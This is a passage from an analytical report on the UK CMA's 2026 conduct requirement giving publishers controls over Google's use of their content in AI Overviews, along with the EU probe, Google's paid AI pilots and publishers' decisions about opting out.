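The CMA rejected some of the publishers' other requests. Many wanted Google to collect pages for AI with a separate crawler, which they could block. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost more. It also declined to require separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

On 3 June 2026, the day Google announced its opt-out, the CMA imposed the final requirement. It was the first conduct requirement under the new regime. The binding text is only a few paragraphs of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* explain how the CMA reads those paragraphs. Google may depart from the notes if it can show the CMA that its own approach complies with the notice.

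### What Google must do

Google must give publishers "effective controls" to withhold their content from training and grounding, in Search and in other products such as the Gemini assistant. For grounding in Search, the controls must work for folders and single pages. Google must adapt the controls as its AI features change. It may not get around them, for example by knowingly paying another company to crawl a site that has opted out. Google may still use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages if whoever compiled them obtained the pages legally.

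These duties apply to what Google shows people in the UK, wherever the publisher is. A newspaper in Ohio therefore has the same rights as one in Leeds over AI Overviews shown in the UK, but the duties don't cover those shown elsewhere. Google went further than the duties require by offering the opt-out worldwide.

Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content and what each control covers, including the main exceptions. It must report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features separately from the rest of Search. Many publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA accepted combined ones. The CMA also expects Google to identify visits that come from AI features, so publishers can use their own analytics to check whether those readers stay or subscribe.

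The attribution duty is looser. Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach them, but it may also consider design and the variety of sources. The CMA considered tying the duty to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but dropped the idea because the term was ambiguous and such sources are technically hard to identify.

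The ban on penalties bears most directly on the Top Stories question. In general search outside the AI features, Google may not try to stop publishers from using the controls or penalise them for it, for example by "downranking" their content. Unlike the other duties, this one isn't limited to results shown in the UK. The CMA added it because publishers might fear that Google would punish a UK opt-out by ranking them lower in other countries.

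Google must also send the CMA regular compliance reports. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, these must explain what Google has done to avoid penalising sites that opt out, and include data such as how many publishers have opted out. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version, which could provide the first official count.

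### Which deadlines Google has met

Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the notice. Google appears to have met the main ones on time, though outsiders can't check all of them.

| Duty | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from grounding in Search, for sites and folders | 3 December 2026 | Worldwide rollout announced on 31 August |
| Opt-out from training, including fine-tuning | 3 December 2026 | Available through Google-Extended, but outsiders can't see what Google trains on |
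| Clicks and click-through rates for AI features | 3 December 2026 | Rollout began on 1 December |
| A way to identify visits from AI features | 3 December 2026 | Unclear |
| Explanations of the controls, of how Google uses content and of attribution | 3 December 2026 | Google published new documentation in November and December |
| First compliance report | 3 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Opt-out from grounding in Search, for single pages | 3 March 2027 | Not yet due |

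Google released the click data late in the period. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google still had nothing to announce a month before the deadline. According to Schwartz, Google then released the data to sites globally, and not only for searches in the UK.

The duty to identify visits is harder to judge. The new Search Console figures are totals, so a newspaper can't use them to tell whether a particular subscriber arrived from an AI Overview.

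*Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026) covers new documents Google published that week on how its AI search chooses pages. The CMA expects such information to be clear and complete. It doesn't appear to have published a verdict on whether Google's explanations meet that standard, and Google's first compliance report isn't due until January.

### Is losing an embedded carousel a penalty?

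Suppose a British newspaper opts out of AI Overviews. Searches about a court case used to show its article in a standalone Top Stories carousel, but Google now puts that carousel inside an AI Overview. If Shehata is right, the newspaper's headline then disappears. Google could argue that the newspaper chose to leave everything in AI Overviews when it opted out. The newspaper could reply that Top Stories was part of ordinary Search until Google moved it, and that the move makes sites lose more by opting out.

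Google has the better case under the ban on penalties. The ban covers disadvantages compared with opted-in sites, but only in general search "outside of search generative AI features", and the CMA names AI Overviews as one of those features. This results page has no Top Stories carousel outside the AI Overview. Neither the newspaper nor its opted-in competitors have a carousel placement in the area the ban covers, so Google treats them alike there.

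The newspaper could argue that the carousel isn't part of the AI feature. The CMA defines these features as "generative AI-dependent", and Google ran Top Stories for years without generative AI. In its notes, the CMA also expects the controls to cover services that produce "a substantial amount of generative output". The carousel is a row of publishers' headlines, so it doesn't fit that description, though the AI Overview around it does.

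If the CMA accepted this argument, the embedded carousel would legally be ordinary Search, and the ban would forbid Google from leaving out a site because it had opted out. But the notice refers to AI Overviews as a whole, and Google presented the carousel as part of an AI response. To accept the argument, the CMA would have to separate the carousel from a feature that both it and Google have so far treated as a single thing.

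Google's motive also matters, because the CMA reads the ban as covering changes in ranking or display "whose purpose" is to disadvantage sites that opt out. Google said the carousel was meant to make timely articles more visible. The timing somewhat supports this, because Google began embedding carousels in the US in June, when only UK sites could opt out and it had no reason to punish American ones. This isn't conclusive, since Google already planned to offer the opt-out worldwide, but a publisher would need better evidence of a bad motive, such as internal documents.

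Another sentence in the CMA's notes seems to help publishers more: opting out should not lead to a publisher "losing features such as snippets". This wording covers the result, whatever Google intended, and many newsrooms would miss a Top Stories placement more than a snippet. But the CMA wrote it to explain the ban, which does not apply within the AI features. It therefore protects standalone carousels well, and Google would fairly clearly be in breach if it removed a site from them because the site had opted out.

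### The better argument for publishers

Publishers have a stronger case under the duty to provide effective controls. In its notes, the CMA says it expects Google not to do anything that would "frustrate the effectiveness of the controls". That expectation has no exception for what happens inside AI features, and a publisher wouldn't have to prove that Google meant to discourage it from opting out.

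The CMA imposed the controls under a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI features alongside its traditional search engine. If a newspaper had to stay in AI Overviews to keep its Top Stories placements, it would have an incentive of that kind.

The narrow reading gives an unsatisfactory result in an extreme case. If Google moved every Top Stories carousel into an AI Overview, a newspaper that opted out would lose all its placements, yet Google would never have treated it worse outside the AI features. The CMA can hardly have intended that. In July, more than four-fifths of the UK carousels NewzDash counted were still standalone, so the actual situation was much milder. The CMA has set no threshold at which the loss from opting out becomes too great.

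Google could reply that the control still works, because it keeps a publisher's articles out of AI answers. The CMA also explicitly allows Google to promote the benefits of being in its AI features. Every link in an AI Overview gives a site some reason not to opt out, so these benefits can't all be unlawful.

It would be sensible to distinguish benefits that Google has added from ones that it has moved. Suppose the newspaper would appear in embedded carousels on 100 searches. On 60 of them, Google used to show a standalone carousel, and on the other 40 it showed no Top Stories. By opting out, the newspaper loses 60 placements it used to have and misses 40 new ones. It has a strong complaint about the 60 but a weak one about the 40. Google may have records that separate the two groups, and the CMA has formal powers to demand evidence.

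The UK rule doesn't clearly require Google to remove the headlines. The controls must cover training and grounding, and Google could show a headline that links to an article without using the article for either. Google chose to make its opt-out remove links as well. It could probably keep an opted-out newspaper in the carousel and still comply with the rule, as long as it didn't use the newspaper's articles to write the summary.

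Some publishers would object to that, because they don't want their names in an AI Overview. A separate choice for the carousel would solve this, but the CMA declined in June to require a choice for each AI feature. It thought that more options could make the controls too complicated, and said it had seen no evidence that publishers needed them. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, and the Professional Publishers Association had warned that Google could bundle features so that publishers felt they had to accept all of them. They can now point to embedded carousels as an example. The CMA might also be able to ask for a separate choice without writing a new rule, under the duty to adapt the controls as AI features change.

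The argument from effectiveness is reasonable but untested. The CMA would probably find it easier to press Google for a change, or to amend the requirement, than to prove that Google has breached the current one.

### What the CMA has said so far

The CMA's final decision, notice and notes don't mention Top Stories. Google was only starting to embed the Top Stories carousels when the CMA published those documents. On 3 August, six days after Shehata's article, the CMA issued a short guide for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The guide repeats that Google must not penalise publishers "in the rest of Search", but doesn't explain how that applies when Google moves a carousel.

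During the CMA's consultation, some respondents argued that AI Overviews were so prominent that publishers might feel unable to opt out. The CMA acknowledged these concerns but still expected the rule to improve publishers' bargaining position. It promised to monitor the changes to Search that Google had announced on 19 May. On 13 July its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that the CMA was ready to bring in further measures, including work on payment for content, if publishers still didn't get fair value.

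Google must now explain the scope of its opt-out, and the CMA expects it to invite and act on feedback where the explanation is unclear. A publisher can now ask Google directly whether the opt-out covers embedded carousels. If Google doesn't answer, the publisher can take a fairly simple complaint to the CMA, which has asked for comments by email or through trade associations. An answer would settle whether the opt-out covers carousels, even if the legal question stayed open.

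A second set of rules, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), is less useful here. The CMA imposed it on 17 June, and it requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. But the CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes* appear to exempt the design and presentation of other search features, which would probably include where Google puts a news carousel.

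The CMA could still learn of a problem through the fair ranking rules. Its *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to pass on publishers' feedback about a "material change" if at least 50 of them respond within 30 business days. It's uncertain whether moving a carousel would count.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission is examining similar questions under EU competition law. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google's use of publishers' content for AI breaks the rules against abusing a dominant position. The case was still open at the end of October 2026, when five French publisher groups added a complaint with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

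The Commission has already sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use the opt-out and what commercial factors would affect the decision (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). Losing Top Stories placements would be an obvious factor. But replies were due on 28 August (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, 2026), three days before Google announced the opt-out's worldwide rollout. NewzDash had also found no embedded carousels in EU countries by then, so most European publishers could only guess what they would lose by opting out.

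The Commission could find it easier than the CMA to take that loss into account. It can ask whether publishers have a real choice, or whether Google uses its power in search to make them supply content to its AI, without deciding whether a carousel falls within the CMA's definition of an AI feature. Google's October expansion of the carousels may give European publishers evidence they didn't have in August. A Commission decision would not bind the CMA, but Google might change the opt-out everywhere to avoid running different versions.

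The European Commission also ruled against Google in a separate case on 23 July. Its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google ranks its own services, such as flight and hotel search, more favourably than the EU's Digital Markets Act allows. The decision concerns how Google treats rival services and doesn't settle what Google may do with publishers' articles.

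## What have publishers done with the choice?

Publishers quoted in the trade press in November 2026 were still holding off on opting out of Google's AI features. They wanted to know how many clicks they would lose, and Google only began providing that figure on 1 December. Google also pays some publishers for content it uses in its AI products, which gives them another reason to stay in.

### The call to use it

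On 30 June, 13 days after the opt-out took effect in the UK, Press Gazette held a panel in London on what publishers should do next. Eugene Huang told the audience it would be "a travesty" if none of them opted out (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*). Huang co-founded Prorata, which sponsored the panel and promises to share revenue with publishers according to how much of their work goes into each AI answer.

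Huang asked publishers to experiment, without urging all of them to leave for good. He argued that the CMA would be watching how the industry and Google responded. He also warned that acting in 18 or 36 months might be too late, because Google could be sending publishers very few readers by then.

The second argument is weaker than it sounds. Falling traffic should make opting out easier, because a newspaper that gets few readers from Google has less to lose. But waiting could still weaken its bargaining position if Google learns to manage without its articles.

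Owen Meredith also thought publishers should look to use the opt-out. He runs public policy at the *Daily Mail* and led the News Media Association, a trade body, until May. The *Mail* was an early investor in Prorata, so the two panellists who argued most clearly for opting out had a business connection. Meredith added that under the CMA's fair ranking rules, a publisher's page should rank above an AI Overview when the page is the most relevant result. That is optimistic, because the rules appear to exempt page design.

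Josh Muncke, who heads generative AI at *The Economist*, was more cautious and called the CMA's ruling "another pathway for us to test and experiment". He expects some publishers to restrict access to their work and try to get readers to visit directly, and the rest to make their work easy for AI systems to find and read. The AI opt-out fits the first strategy much better than the second.

### Google's deals with publishers

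Google has "reportedly threatened" to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out of AI Overviews, according to Tobitt's article. A publisher can therefore still opt out, but it might lose a deal by doing so. The line under the headline makes a stronger claim than the article supports, that new Google deals "mean publishers can't opt out of AI indexing".

Those deals are part of the News AI pilot, which Google announced in December 2025. *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* were among the first partners, according to The Information, a technology news site. Google promotes participating publishers in AI-written "article overviews" in Google News and its Gemini chatbot.

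In return, Google wants broad rights to use the publishers' content, possibly including for AI training. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* attributes this to a June report in The Information, which cited an unnamed source. Publishers that decline will eventually lose the annual fee Google pays to feature their articles in Google News, because Google plans to end that older programme. A Google spokesperson's reply, quoted by PYMNTS, described the pilot as a way to explore how AI can bring publishers "more engaged audiences" and did not mention training or the fee.

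Google would have no obvious technical reason to require newspapers in the pilot to stay in AI Overviews. The AI opt-out doesn't cover Google News or the Gemini app, so a newspaper could supply article overviews there and still keep its work out of AI Overviews in Search. If Google refuses to allow this, it is making a commercial demand. But the evidence that it refuses is second-hand, and a newspaper would need to check its own contract.

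The pilot has grown quickly, reaching 400 publications by 15 October according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us* (2026), though one company can own many publications. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported that Google had acknowledged paying participants to use their content to develop new AI features. Google could be training models on the articles, or only giving them to a feature to summarise.

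Google also runs a separate scheme, the AI contribution pilot. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, explain that Google pays a publisher when it judges that the publisher's content has contributed significantly to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. The publisher sees a monthly sum in Search Console, but not how Google calculated it. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the scheme looked like "a legal fig leaf".

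Publishers can leave this pilot whenever they like, so joining doesn't commit them to staying in AI Overviews. But Google pays only for content it uses, so a site that opts out would presumably earn nothing more from AI Overviews or AI Mode. It might still earn something from Gemini, unless it also blocked Google-Extended.

About 100 publishers were taking part by September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Its figures, as relayed by Keys (2026) in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search*, show that at least one large publication had earned more than $1 million. Smaller ones had received around $50,000 to $60,000 since joining, and a few were getting well under $1,000 a month.

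Even a small payment can affect the decision. Suppose a local news site gets $500 a month from the pilot and earns two cents in advertising per visit. The payment equals the advertising revenue from 25,000 visits a month, which the site would have to add to the visits it expects to lose by opting out.

Keys describes the scheme as aimed at larger news publishers, but Davies and Guaglione found that it appealed more to small and mid-sized ones and had spread far beyond news. Some of the largest publishers negotiate their own terms. The *Financial Times*, for example, announced a licensing deal with Google in February, according to PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge* (2026).

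### Waiting for click data

Publishers complained about missing data from the start. Southern's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (2026) pointed out in June that Google had released the control without the click figures site owners needed to decide whether to use it. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* called the result "a theoretical right".

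Five months later, little had changed. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Digiday story, quotes Chris Dicker, chief executive of the company that owns the product review site Trusted Reviews. "Everyone is holding off," Dicker said, because publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Dicker knows his own company's plans, but his claim about other publishers is only an impression.

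The *Daily Mail*'s position is less clear. A picture caption in Abu-Fadel's article lists it among the publishers waiting for click data, but the text doesn't. The article quotes Carly Steven, the *Mail*'s director of ecommerce and commercial editorial, who said in October, "It does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are." That is a reason not to opt out, and its emphasis differs noticeably from Meredith's in June. Their jobs may explain the difference, since Meredith deals with regulators and Steven needs readers for commercial articles.

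Muncke had welcomed the chance to experiment, but said his team at The Economist Group had not yet tested the controls. He wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls".

Another obstacle, according to Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, was that publishers had to leave all of Google's AI search features or none of them. David Buttle, who founded the publishers' coalition SPUR, made a similar point about Discover, where AI summaries can be prominent. SPUR includes more than 30 news publishers and wants a standard way for AI companies to report how they use content.

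Buttle thinks Google wants to keep publishers in its AI products by sending them just enough readers that they don't demand anything else in return. Google's more prominent links and news carousels fit that theory, but they also fit Google's explanation that it wants to help people find websites. The contribution pilot complicates the theory because Google is paying some publishers as well as sending them readers.

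Dicker had expected the click data shortly before Black Friday, a bad time for a shopping site to risk its visibility on Google. Southern reported that it arrived on 1 December, four days after Black Friday but still in the Christmas shopping season. A four-week test starting then would also run through the holidays, when people search differently. January would be a better time to start.

Wilson-Beales advised publishers that day to tell whoever makes the decision how many clicks are at stake in each section of the site. His article doesn't name a publisher that had already decided, and a large company would probably want more than a few days of data before deciding.

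The best-documented opt-out is still Shepard's temporary test, which Southern covered in November, but his site doesn't publish news. A newspaper could have excluded its whole site or one section without telling anyone.

Google's first compliance report, due by 3 January, should tell the CMA how many publishers have opted out. If few have, the CMA will have to work out why in order to learn from the industry's response, as Huang hopes it will. Publishers might be content with the AI features, afraid of losing traffic or still studying their click data.

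### The advice for and against

Shehata recommends that most publishers block Google-Extended unless they have a paid agreement with Google or a strategic reason to support Gemini. Members of the News AI pilot may well fall under that exception. He tells publishers to be "much more careful" with the AI opt-out, because it removes clickable links.

That is a sensible default, since only the AI opt-out has a known drawback in Search. Publishers may soon be able to follow the first half of the advice more widely, because Bing has also said it will honour the shared signal against AI training that Google plans to support (Rijo, 2026, *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule*).

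Shehata suggests that publishers that mainly want to protect particular passages mark them with data-nosnippet. A newspaper could do this for the key section of an exclusive interview, though Google could still get the same facts from a competitor's rewrite.

Rahul Jain goes further than Shehata, writing in a LinkedIn post quoted by Search Engine Journal, "Opting out of Google’s AI Overviews will hurt most publishers more than it helps." He argued that opting out takes a site away from where people are looking. Jain runs Noble, which sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, so he has a commercial interest in companies staying in. He also made the argument before Google released the control, so he had no results from it to draw on.

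An article in Search Engine Land makes the same case with the travel company Expedia. If Expedia opted out, people would still plan vacations, and Google would show them another company. The argument fits Expedia better than it fits a newspaper. Expedia earns money when someone books a trip, so an AI answer that mentions it can bring in a customer. A newspaper sells the information itself, which an AI answer can give readers for free.

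eMarketer's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty* takes a more favourable view of opting out, calling the control "a low-risk lever" because Google doesn't lower a site's ordinary rankings for using it. But a site that opts out can still lose the clicks it gets from links in Google's AI features, even if its rankings don't change.

Supporters can also argue that staying in isn't safe. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reports on an Association of Online Publishers study of eight British publishers, which projects that search traffic from Google will halve by the third quarter of 2027. The forecast supports Huang's sense of urgency, but it isn't evidence that leaving would help, because the AI Overview still appears if only one publisher opts out.

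The better argument for opting out is that it gives publishers bargaining power, but this depends on many of them acting together. Huang recommended joining groups such as SPUR while also negotiating individual deals. Others at the event worried that publishers would abandon a joint effort for quick money. Google's pilots offer them payment, and each publisher that accepts has less reason to opt out with the others.

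A publisher can follow both Huang's call to experiment and Shehata's call for caution. It can exclude one section, measure the result and opt back in if it loses too much.

### How the choice differs between three sites

Suppose three US sites each get 100,000 clicks a month from Google Search, including 10,000 from source links in AI features. The first, an entertainment news site, gets 30,000 of its clicks from Top Stories on trending searches. The second, a health publisher, gets 5,000 that way. The third reviews garden tools and never appears in Top Stories. The table uses NewzDash's July rates, on the assumption that people click equally often on both kinds of carousel.

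| Site | Clicks from AI source links | Clicks from embedded carousels | Total at stake if Shehata is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment news | 10,000 | About 10,500 | About 20,500 |
| Health | 10,000 | About 80 | About 10,100 |
| Garden tools | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |

If Shehata's claim is true, the entertainment site has twice as many clicks at stake. It has good reason to keep its news in the AI features until someone tests the claim. To try the opt-out, it could start with a folder of old interviews or reviews, which rarely appear in Top Stories.

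The health publisher can practically ignore Top Stories. AI Overviews matter much more to it because they are common on health searches. It may get many clicks from them and also lose many readers to them. Its editors may worry that Google will drop an important warning when it shortens medical advice. Opting out would stop Google from using the publisher's page, but people would still see a summary, possibly based on a less careful source.

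The garden site can ignore Shehata's claim. Its closest published comparison is Shepard's site. If the garden site tests tools nobody else has tested, Google may struggle to replace its reviews, and opting out could bring some readers back. If hundreds of sites offer similar reviews, Google can use one of those instead, and the garden site would probably lose most of its 10,000 clicks.
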